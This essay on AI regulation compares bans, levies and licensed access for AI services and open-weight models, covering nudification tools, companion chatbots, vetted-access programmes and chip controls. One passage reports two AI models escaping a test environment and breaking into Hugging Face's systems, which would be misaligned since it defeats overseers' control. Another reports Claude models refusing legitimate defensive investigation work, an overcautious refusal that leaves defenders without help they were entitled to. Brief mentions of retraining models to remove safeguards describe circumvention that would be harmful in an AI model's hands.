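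This is probably the best theoretical argument for banning AI services that criminals want more than other people do. It would fail if the regulator learned that the customers who want a service most do the least harm, as may be true of a coding assistant whose heaviest users are professional engineers. The best policy would then be a uniform levy equal to the average harm. Providers hold much of the relevant data. A regulator that looks only at the worst case also ignores how unlikely it may be.

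Limits can also create uncertainty. Aldy and Armitage, in *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty*, point out that firms under a cap with tradable permits have to forecast permit prices, and that their mistakes lead to wasteful investment. A tax removes the need for this forecast, and so does a complete ban, since there are no permits to buy.

### Damage that nobody can pay for

The developers of the most capable AI models could be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe, because the harm might far exceed their assets. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Tsalidis (2026) warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. This warning can be extended into an argument for a ban, on the grounds that if no one could compensate for the loss,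 the state should prevent the activity instead of charging a levy on it.

Many writers who share the worry propose financial measures instead of prohibition. Tsalidis wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for catastrophic harm whether or not it was careless. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carries a proposal to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, on the model of the associations that cover failed insurers in American states. An essay in Noema recommends punitive damages for near misses, so that a company whose system causes modest harm that could easily have become a disaster pays for the risk as well as the harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. Each of these measures would raise more money or collect it sooner, and would improve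 incentives, but none could compensate people who had died.

Economists who have modelled the problem give bans a limited role. Chen and Hua (2026) study liability for AI-powered products, such as self-driving vehicles, that carry both ordinary risks and a small risk of harm on a huge scale. Making companies pay more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents can help by discouraging them from giving the AI too much autonomy. But when research could target the extreme risk specifically, no liability rule produces the ideal result. An earlier version, *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), reached the same conclusion, and the published version adds that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability. This does not show how either would compare with a levy that companies pay in advance.

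Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a levy on a risky technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the technology is best adopted gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. In an illustration with a 20% initial chance of disaster, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage. Private firms adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

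The remedy that works perfectly is a sector-specific tax equal to μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g). Here μ is the chance of a disaster, λ the rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The gap δ − γ is the part of the damage that firms ignore, Q is the technology's quality, ρ is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate. In the paper's illustrative values, μ is 20%, λ is 5% a year, η is one half, ρ is 4% and g is 2.6%. With these values, a sector that could suffer yearly damage of four times its output, half of which its firms ignore, would initially owe a tax of about 71% of its output. A tax that high would probably work like a ban, except that it eventually falls to zero if no disaster occurs.

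A single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough. It delays adoption everywhere, but the sectors whose firms have least to lose still adopt first, and those may be the most dangerous to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They show that a state can always improve on having no rules by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it looks safer, and that adding a uniform tax is better still. Their model therefore supports temporary bans on high-damage uses when the state cannot tailor taxes to each sector.

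Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes known over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's model, people learn mainly through use, so a ban prevents them from gaining the knowledge that would justify lifting it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning through use could be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors. Their model, like Gans's, has no offshore supplier, so closing a sector ends use of the technology there.

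### Which breach is easier to prove

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue for limits on the grounds that they can make offenders cheaper to catch. Their main example is the American laws that forbid selling alcohol on Sundays. A state could instead charge extra tax on Sunday sales, so that people who badly wanted a drink could still buy one. But shopkeepers could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through the accounts to catch them. Under the ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop to see whether it is open.

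They put this into a simple model. Suppose half the firms in an industry gain $12 from some activity, half gain $4, and each firm does $10 of harm. With no rule, the average firm does $2 more harm than good. A $10 tax would be ideal, because only the firms that gain $12 would carry on, and the net gain averaged across all firms would be $1, compared with zero under a ban. Now suppose an enforcer values a conviction at $5, proving a breach in court costs $3, and finding out whether a firm has paid its tax costs another $4. Enforcing the ban costs $3, which is worthwhile, but enforcing the tax costs $7, so nobody does it and all the firms carry on untaxed. The ban is then the best rule available, although the tax would be better if someone could collect it.

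Weitzman had made a similar point in a footnote. The pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

Glaeser and Shleifer think the argument is especially important where private citizens do much of the detecting. A parent who finds a banned nudification site can report it immediately, but cannot tell whether a taxed one has paid its levy.

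Glaeser and Shleifer's model assumes that detecting a breach of a ban takes almost no effort, but sellers may go into hiding once their trade is illegal. A nudification service that moves from a public website to a private chat group is harder to detect than a shop that opens illegally on Sunday. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that simple rules also encourage people to get around them. When Mexico forbade its banks to borrow abroad, the banks did so anyway through elaborate swap contracts. Similarly, the makers of an illegal undressing tool might relabel it as a way to try on swimwear.

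A levy would also be much easier to audit at some AI companies than at others. A large provider already meters its customers' requests to bill for them, so auditing a levy might be little harder than auditing a sales tax. A small site that takes cryptocurrency and keeps no records would be much harder to audit. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument therefore applies better to disreputable sites than to large providers.

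### Price as permission

People who regard nudification as sexual abuse object to selling permission for it at any price. Most supporters of levies would agree about this case. The argument matters more if a price changes how people think about conduct they previously avoided because it was wrong.

The best-known evidence is a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, reported in Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late, and dropped it after twelve weeks. The other four centres never charged a fine. At the six centres, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it did not fall after the fine ended.

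The usual explanation, which *Is a Fine Still a Price?* tested again with online surveys, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra care into something parents could buy. Late parents came to see themselves as customers rather than as people imposing on the teacher, and apparently still did after the service became free again. If a levy had the same effect on AI, it could increase the use of services that people now hesitate to try, and repealing it might not restore the hesitation.

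There are good reasons not to give this result too much weight. The experiment tested only a small fine. The parents knew the teachers and saw them every day, whereas someone using an anonymous website may feel no guilt to begin with, so a price could not remove it. A levy would also usually be charged to the company, so its customers might see only a higher price, with no sign that the state approved of the service.

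A closer example involving AI came in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking its AI tool, Grok, to undress real women or put them in bikinis. Researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour (Nolan, 2026). On 8 January, Grok announced on X that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. According to Holyrood, subscribers had given the company their names and payment details, but everyone else could still use the feature through Grok's separate app and website.

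According to SpaceDaily, the British prime minister's office called the change "not a solution" and an insult to victims of sexual violence because it made creating unlawful images a premium service. A spokesperson added that it proved X could move quickly when it wanted to, and that the government would support any action by Ofcom, the media regulator (TechSpot). On 14 January, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block also applied to premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Three weeks later, Britain's offence of creating such images came into force.

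X's paywall only loosely resembled a levy, because the charge was not tied to the harm, the company kept the money, and a free route stayed open. Supporters of levies could still point to some benefits. The number of explicit images from Grok fell noticeably after the free feature on X was removed, and the remaining users were easier to trace. But victims and ministers cared less about the number of images than about the company still offering the service. The company stopped trying to sell it within a week.

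### A ban for adults who have not complained

Bans on nudification protect people who never agreed to have their images used. Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill, which targets chatbots that seek "emotional intimacy", goes further because it would also protect adults from a service they have chosen. The bill could also bring new safety standards for social media, games and apps. According to TechRadar, the governing Labor party says it will provide a safe online environment for all Australians, while critics call it an "Orwellian" system of censorship. The government hopes to pass it by the end of the year.

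The arguments from catastrophe and from price as permission give little support to a ban on companion chatbots, because a chatbot that encourages dependence does not threaten the whole country, and the person it harms is usually the customer. Kang's reasoning supports the ban better. If the people who most want an artificial companion are also the ones it harms most, a levy on subscriptions would drive away casual users, who were in little danger, while dependent users would stay and pay more. A ban would at least treat both groups alike. But if the keenest users are mostly housebound or bereaved people who benefit from the company, a ban would hurt them by taking the service away, whereas a levy would let them keep it at a higher price.

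A levy could also target a company's design choices instead of its subscriptions, as Popa-Wyatt proposes for social media. A similar charge might rise with the features that keep people talking late at night. A company could then lower its bill by changing the product, and its users could keep using it.

The Australian ban would also be harder to enforce than a ban on Sunday liquor sales. An inspector can see that a shop is open, but has to read conversations to judge whether a chatbot is seeking intimacy or just being polite. A company cannot be sure in advance whether its chatbot complies, so a cautious company may make it colder than the law requires, and users who dislike the change may look for another provider.

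## The case for licensed access

Supporters of licensed access think a state should distinguish between users such as a housebound widower and a troubled teenager. A ban on companion chatbots would exclude both, and a levy would charge them the same price. Supporters see the main choice as who may supply a service, who may use it, and on what terms. Age checks for chatbots work this way, as does the European rule that a tool for intimate images must collect consent. Many countries also license their legal gambling markets.

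A licence can depend on facts about a customer that a price cannot reveal. In Kang's analysis, a ban looked better than a levy for a hacking assistant whose 100 subscribers gain a total of $1,750 a month from it, while some of them do $2,000 of harm. If ten subscribers do $200 of harm each, a check on identity and employment that costs $3 a subscriber might identify nine of them. In the worst case, all nine are among the half of subscribers who value the tool at $30, so refusing them loses $270 of benefit. After subtracting $300 for the checks and $200 for the harm done by the tenth, society is still $980 a month better off than under a ban. The gain would be $130 if the check identified only four of the ten, but a ban would be better if it identified three. People who fail the check may switch to an unlicensed tool, but they could also do that under a ban, and some honest subscribers would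 then switch too.

### When developers and regulators disagree

The danger of a new AI model is harder to deal with because nobody knows how large it is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax cannot produce the right amount of testing in this situation. Their model has one developer, N people and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or try it on a limited group. A trial may produce public information about the harm, and the developer can then expand or withdraw the AI in the second. Developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic each one is.

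Let v be what a user gains from the AI, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let h be the harm that each additional user does to each of N people. The number χ measures how much of this harm the developer suffers itself, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as anyone else. Society should release the AI when v ≥ (N + χ)h. Without regulation, the developer releases it when v ≥ χh, and its estimate of h is lower than society's. The developer therefore ignores the harm to other people and underestimates the harm to itself.

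A trial on m users produces information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes information certain and α is below 1, so the early users teach the most. The best size for a trial is

m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)).

Λ is the expected later gain per person from being able to release an AI that proves safe, divided by the expected net loss from each trial user now. If the second period counts for more than the first, Λ rises in proportion. An optimistic developer expects a larger gain and perhaps a smaller loss, so it wants a larger trial.

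Suppose a million people would each gain $10 per period from a new service, and the developer bears none of the harm. The service is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $2,020 of harm to others per user. The expected harm is $1,010 per user, so each trial user has an expected net cost to society of $1,000. The expected later gain is $5 per person, which makes Λ 0.005. If κ is 10,000, α is one half and the two periods count equally, the best trial has 625 users and a 25% chance of showing whether the service is harmful. The expected gain from the trial is $1.25 million, and its expected cost is $625,000.

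Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the service is harmless. If it must pay for harm after it occurs, it expects to pay only $202 a user, so it runs a trial on 10,000 people. A developer more than about 99.5% sure would release the service to everyone at once. A levy equal to society's expected harm works much better, because the developer then pays $1,010 for each trial user whatever it believes. But it still overrates the chance of a good result, so it runs a trial on 2,025 people.

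| Rule | Users in the first period | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000,000 | −$2 billion |
| Payment for harm afterwards | 10,000 | −$5 million |
| Levy equal to expected harm | 2,025 | $225,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Licensed trial, then approval or withdrawal | 625 | $625,000 |

A higher levy would correct the size of the trial if the regulator knew what this developer believed. But if the regulator asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic in order to pay less, and a single rate cannot suit several developers with different beliefs.

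Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The regulator first allows either a full release or a trial of limited size, then approves or withdraws the AI based on the trial's results. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs. Developers who are at least as optimistic as society all want at least 625 trial users, so they use their full allowance. When expected harm is smaller than the benefit, the regulator allows full release at once.

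The licence still works if the developer cannot pay for a disaster, or if users overlook harm to themselves. Overlooked harm matters for companion chatbots. Users who do not notice a harm will pay as if it did not exist, so the developer has even less reason to hold back.

The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the result depends on whether the regulator or the developer is right. If the developer in the example is right that the service is probably harmless, a trial of 625 people is far too small. It has a three-in-four chance of being inconclusive, and the regulator would then withdraw a service that is probably worth $10 million a period. The authors accept that making developers pay damages after harm occurs works better when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce the damages. They also mention the risk that large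 firms will capture the regulator.

The model leaves out rival suppliers, licensed or unlicensed. If one in a thousand of the people kept waiting in the example used an equally dangerous unlicensed version, they would together do about $1 million of net harm, more than the trial's whole gain. The model also assumes that every user does the same harm and that the developer can withdraw the AI. If release is irreversible, as with open weights, trials lose their purpose and the regulator can only allow or forbid release.

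### Limits that move with the evidence

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator knows how much a trial of any size is likely to reveal, and that everyone sees the results. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), by contrast, the developer learns privately as it works, and the regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything at all. The regulator therefore looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across every possible way the developer could learn.

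Under that rule, a developer pays a fixed fee to start risky work and may then continue up to a hard limit. Because the fee does not rise as the work goes on, it does not distort the developer's decision to stop. If a developer becomes worried enough to stop early, the regulator, which is more cautious than the developer, would want it to stop too.

The hard limit protects against a developer who grows more confident only because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident at each stage of development. After ten stages without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 26%. That may be low enough for the developer to continue but far too high for the public. A steady tax on each stage cannot prevent this, because a developer who becomes confident enough may pay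 it and continue, and in the worst case the damage has no upper bound.

According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, when the regulator is learning too, the best rule raises or lowers the limit as the regulator's own view of safety changes, regardless of how optimistic the developer is. This suits AI services that companies update every few months better than a single trial and verdict would. But it works only if the regulator has staff who can form a view without relying on the developer.

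### Vetted users and the American framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a form of licensed access in 2026 without any law requiring it. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June, participants had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was adding roughly 150 organisations to the programme.

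In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. When it blocks a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, it can pass the question to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also lists the US government and approved biology researchers as Mythos users. Anthropic kept the two versions when it released 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

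OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets trusted defenders use new models before the general public, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. OpenAI also has a consortium called Daybreak for its cybersecurity model.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of the limited trials in their model, but it only partly fits. Anthropic chose the first users for their trustworthiness, so their experience shows a good deal about what the AI can do but little about what thieves would do with it. Glasswing also gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have comparable tools, a benefit that the researchers' model leaves out.

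The American government then took a role in choosing the users. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

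Critics soon argued that the government was licensing models anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos temporarily. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

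Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He develops the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to a licence, but together the government's actions determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic can hardly treat a government request as optional. This view extends beyond Trump's opponents on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

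The argument convincingly describes how the companies behaved in June, but a real licensing system would have published criteria, a route of appeal and a legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that a mandatory scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one. The White House finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework resembles the two-stage rule the economists recommend.

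### Objections and replies

Licensing takes time. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that it could slow progress and protect established firms from newcomers. AEI prefers standards that practitioners develop from experience. The American delays have been short so far. OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and reports of government clearance for a broad launch came on 8 July. But a 30-day delay matters when Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in about three months. Supporters can reply that the two-stage rule holds back only models whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. That reply is weaker where the regulator selects models by hacking ability alone, as under the American order, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may do more good than harm.

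Power over access also invites favouritism. Conner imagines a government secretly giving one political party a new model before an election and denying it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, fears that officials could use their veto to extract concessions, including limits on speech. Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), only the big companies have read the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that companies working with open-weight models are unsure whether they could submit those models for review.

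Conner replies that the executive should keep the power to restrict a model, but only temporarily and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the June action arbitrary. Letting companies choose who gets access would not remove favouritism either, since their early partners have often included major customers.

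Vetting and monitoring also require records about users. Forrester says that Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, with no exceptions, and warns that safety monitoring is now close to possible government access. A provider needs some record to find out what else a suspicious account has done, and a short retention period limits the exposure. But the 30-day rule covers ordinary customers as well as vetted ones. A law firm with confidential files might reasonably prefer to run a model on its own machines, and its departure would lower the channelling rate without making anybody safer.

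Refusals can drive away legitimate users too. Anthropic says that Fable passes questions to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, which could still mean up to 50,000 in every million. The two-level arrangement should help, because a hospital's security team that Fable refuses can apply for Mythos, and most other people still get some answer. It does less for students, freelancers and small foreign firms, who may have honest reasons for asking but no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic plans a broader trusted-access programme, whose value will depend largely on how many of these users it admits.

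A licence also does not restrict models outside its scope. The American framework covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). As Fortune notes, it therefore appears to miss the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

### Combining a licence with a levy

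A state can both license a service and charge for it. In the example of the limited trial, the regulator could allow 625 trial users and charge $1,010 for each, the expected harm per user, for a total of $631,250. Even a developer as pessimistic as society would accept, because it would still expect a profit of $625,000 after paying the levy. The cap prevents an optimistic developer from running too large a trial, and the levy raises money for the people exposed to the risk.

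The levy becomes more useful after approval, because a licence alone gives the developer little reason to reduce the remaining harm. A levy that falls as the harm falls would reward a better filter, as in the earlier example of the coding assistant.

In theory, a tax can be designed to have the same effect as a licence. Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that is zero if the developer chooses the right number of users and otherwise takes all its revenue or more. The regulator would need the same knowledge to set this tax as to set the licence, so the tax would save no administrative work.

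Koh and Sanguanmoo's starting fee is another combination, but a large fee could favour established firms. A bill of $631,250 would be a minor expense for a leading laboratory but could stop a start-up from running a trial. Charging by the number of trial users helps, since a small company can run a smaller trial and pay less, though it will also learn less. The fee and the levy together must also be low enough that they don't push customers to suppliers that never apply for a licence.

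## The case against restricting access to models that can be copied

Bans, licences and levies on sales all apply to sellers, so they don't affect anyone who runs a downloaded model at home. Some critics think this gap matters more than the choice among the three.

Developers lose control of open-weight models once they release them. People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Users also give up little quality by choosing open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best ones less than a year behind the best closed models.

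### Gomes's three regimes

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to open-weight models without offering a governed alternative may move the risk instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people to use AI through informal channels, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to shift to providers outside Western rules. In each case, activity that auditors can now partly see would move to where they can see almost nothing.

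The concern for poorer countries is that few places have the necessary chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models. A country without them cannot train a large model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers. Gomes accepts that people who download a model can also strip out its safeguards.

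The paper compares three regimes. Under restriction alone, users move to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, and the state knows less than before. Under restriction with a governed alternative, the state also offers monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. More users then stay on services that auditors can check, though people who want to avoid oversight still leave. Under openness with hardware governance, which Gomes prefers, anyone may have the weights, and the safeguards are built into the chips that run them.

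The main hardware proposal is FlexHEG, which would put a tamper-proof security processor on AI chips. A chip could then prove, for example, that a training run used less than a set amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes would start with three rules: chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, they would check in regularly with a licensing authority, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. The last rule seems to prevent open release of those models, which makes the third regime less open than its name suggests.

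Gomes mostly documents evasion of other rules. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that people evade hardware controls. By 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million of them, and free programs could run compressed versions on home computers. A substitute therefore exists, but the supply grew while downloading was legal, so its growth doesn't show that restrictions drive people to it.

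The closest evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People do break workplace bans, but the providers of those tools could still see the requests, even if employers could not. The survey also did not count how many employees obeyed.

The rest is inference, since the paper does not measure the displacement share for any AI service, and the second and third regimes are predictions about policies that nobody has tried in full. Gomes claims that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but that displacement may offset the gain if there is no governed alternative.

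People can also use open models without the state's knowledge. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track because a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products. This happened without a ban, as Washington had imposed none as of October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Gomes's warning is therefore stronger for services that a company hosts. If a rule drives someone from a hosted chatbot to a model run at home, the provider can no longer see that person's use. A rule against downloads causes no such loss for the state, which could not see the use of downloaded models in the first place.

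Gomes also argues that restricting downloads addresses only part of the problem. In a 2024 experiment, researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own interface, for less than $0.20. This is a weakness in closed models, but OpenAI could inspect the examples, refuse them or close the feature, which nobody can do for a model on somebody else's computer.

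### Rules for harmful acts

Advocates of open release argue that the state should place few restrictions on models and focus on how people use them. Their main recent statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July signed by companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

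The signatories admit that developers cannot control released weights, but oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They also say that closed models can fail or be breached, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature limits could drive innovation overseas.

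Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example of safeguards on closed models hindering defenders. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The investigators made progress after switching to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Vetted access to a less restricted closed model might also have worked, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand.

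Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, proposes a more detailed scheme in *Responsibility follows control*. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, sites that distribute models for accurate information about their origin, product builders for what their software may do, and users for deliberate misuse. A government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just shift access to another country or channel. In July Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he thought it was only a matter of time before one did.

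The second condition turns Gomes's worry into a demanding legal test. A single country could rarely meet it for a foreign model, because the developer could publish the weights elsewhere.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier with a model whose weights can be downloaded than with a hosted service. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, nobody could have withdrawn it after the first bank reported a breach. The remaining remedy is to punish the attacker, which can work well for some harms, and Britain's offence of creating intimate images without consent already covers people who use a model at home. But punishment is a poor remedy for an attack that kills thousands of people.

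### Controls on chips, cloud computing and release

Others start from the same premise and conclude that the state should act before a copy exists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took this position in July. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He wants governments instead to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from weaker competition, but the ban Amodei opposes would have helped it more directly.

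Computing power is attractive to regulate because officials can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular buyers, and because very few companies make the best chips. The Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 that chips for the most advanced models work only under a continuously renewed licence and reveal their location. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) criticised the US government's decision that December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.

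In January 2025 the US government adopted a broad upstream policy that covered chips, cloud computing and the theft of model weights, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes. But the policy exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", a phrase quoted in the forum post *The open weight paradox*. The government withdrew it in May 2025.

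Release is the last point at which a developer can control a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours releasing weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users. Z.ai voluntarily took a milder step in August, when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at hacking (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

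Critics doubt that the chip controls have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser (*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026) point out that China's gap with the United States narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. They think the restrictions may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. Amodei blames smuggling and distillation for much of China's progress. Both explanations fit the narrowing gap, and nobody knows how capable Chinese models would be without the chip controls.

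Upstream control also does little to prevent some of the harms that ordinary people suffer. Limits on new chips might slow the development of the next powerful hacking model, but a nudification tool needs only a small image model, and people already have copies of those.

A state could also move the levy upstream, to chips. In August 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The arrangement's legality is contested, but it shows that a state could collect a chip levy from only a few companies. But a chip levy, like Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity, cannot be set higher for riskier services.

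### Why friction can be enough

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies to advocates of open release that making a dangerous model inconvenient to use can prevent a great deal of harm, even if determined users get round the rule. Most people take the easiest route. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. Users would then have trouble finding the weights on the big sharing sites or running them on the big clouds, since American law can reach both. The models would still circulate illegally, but they would have little appeal to ordinary companies. MacCarthy argues that gun laws have likewise greatly improved public safety even though criminals break them.

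The size of the best models strengthens this argument. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At one byte each, they fill 744 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. Most people therefore have to use such a model through an operator, whom the state may be able to reach. People can run smaller models on their own machines, and the developers of Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models, published compressed versions for this purpose in February 2026.

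Gomes prefers a comparison with encryption. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and failed, because anyone could copy the code. MacCarthy's list of laws worth having despite evasion includes those against child sexual abuse images, which anyone can also copy. The examples are compatible because the laws had different aims. Export rules on encryption were useless unless they kept the software from capable foreign users, whereas a law against abuse images does some good each time it stops someone. Restrictions that only make access harder should therefore help most where harm grows with the number of users, as with companion chatbots or nudification. They help much less against biological weapons, where one determined user could be enough to cause the harm.

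### What has changed since 2023

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential early plan for licensing the most capable models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues worried that strict rules would drive AI companies abroad. They suggested applying the rules to whatever models people in a country can use, relying on the friction of relocating, since people "are unlikely to move to a different jurisdiction to access different models".

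Hardly anyone would emigrate to use a chatbot, but users no longer need to, because foreign developers publish their models' weights. Anderljung and colleagues warned that models could spread through open release, copying and theft, and noted that people had posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its limited release. They also wrote that other developers commonly matched a new result within one to two years.

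Open models now trail the best closed models by less time. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Z.ai answered with GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and anyone could download GLM-5.2 by 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that it trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

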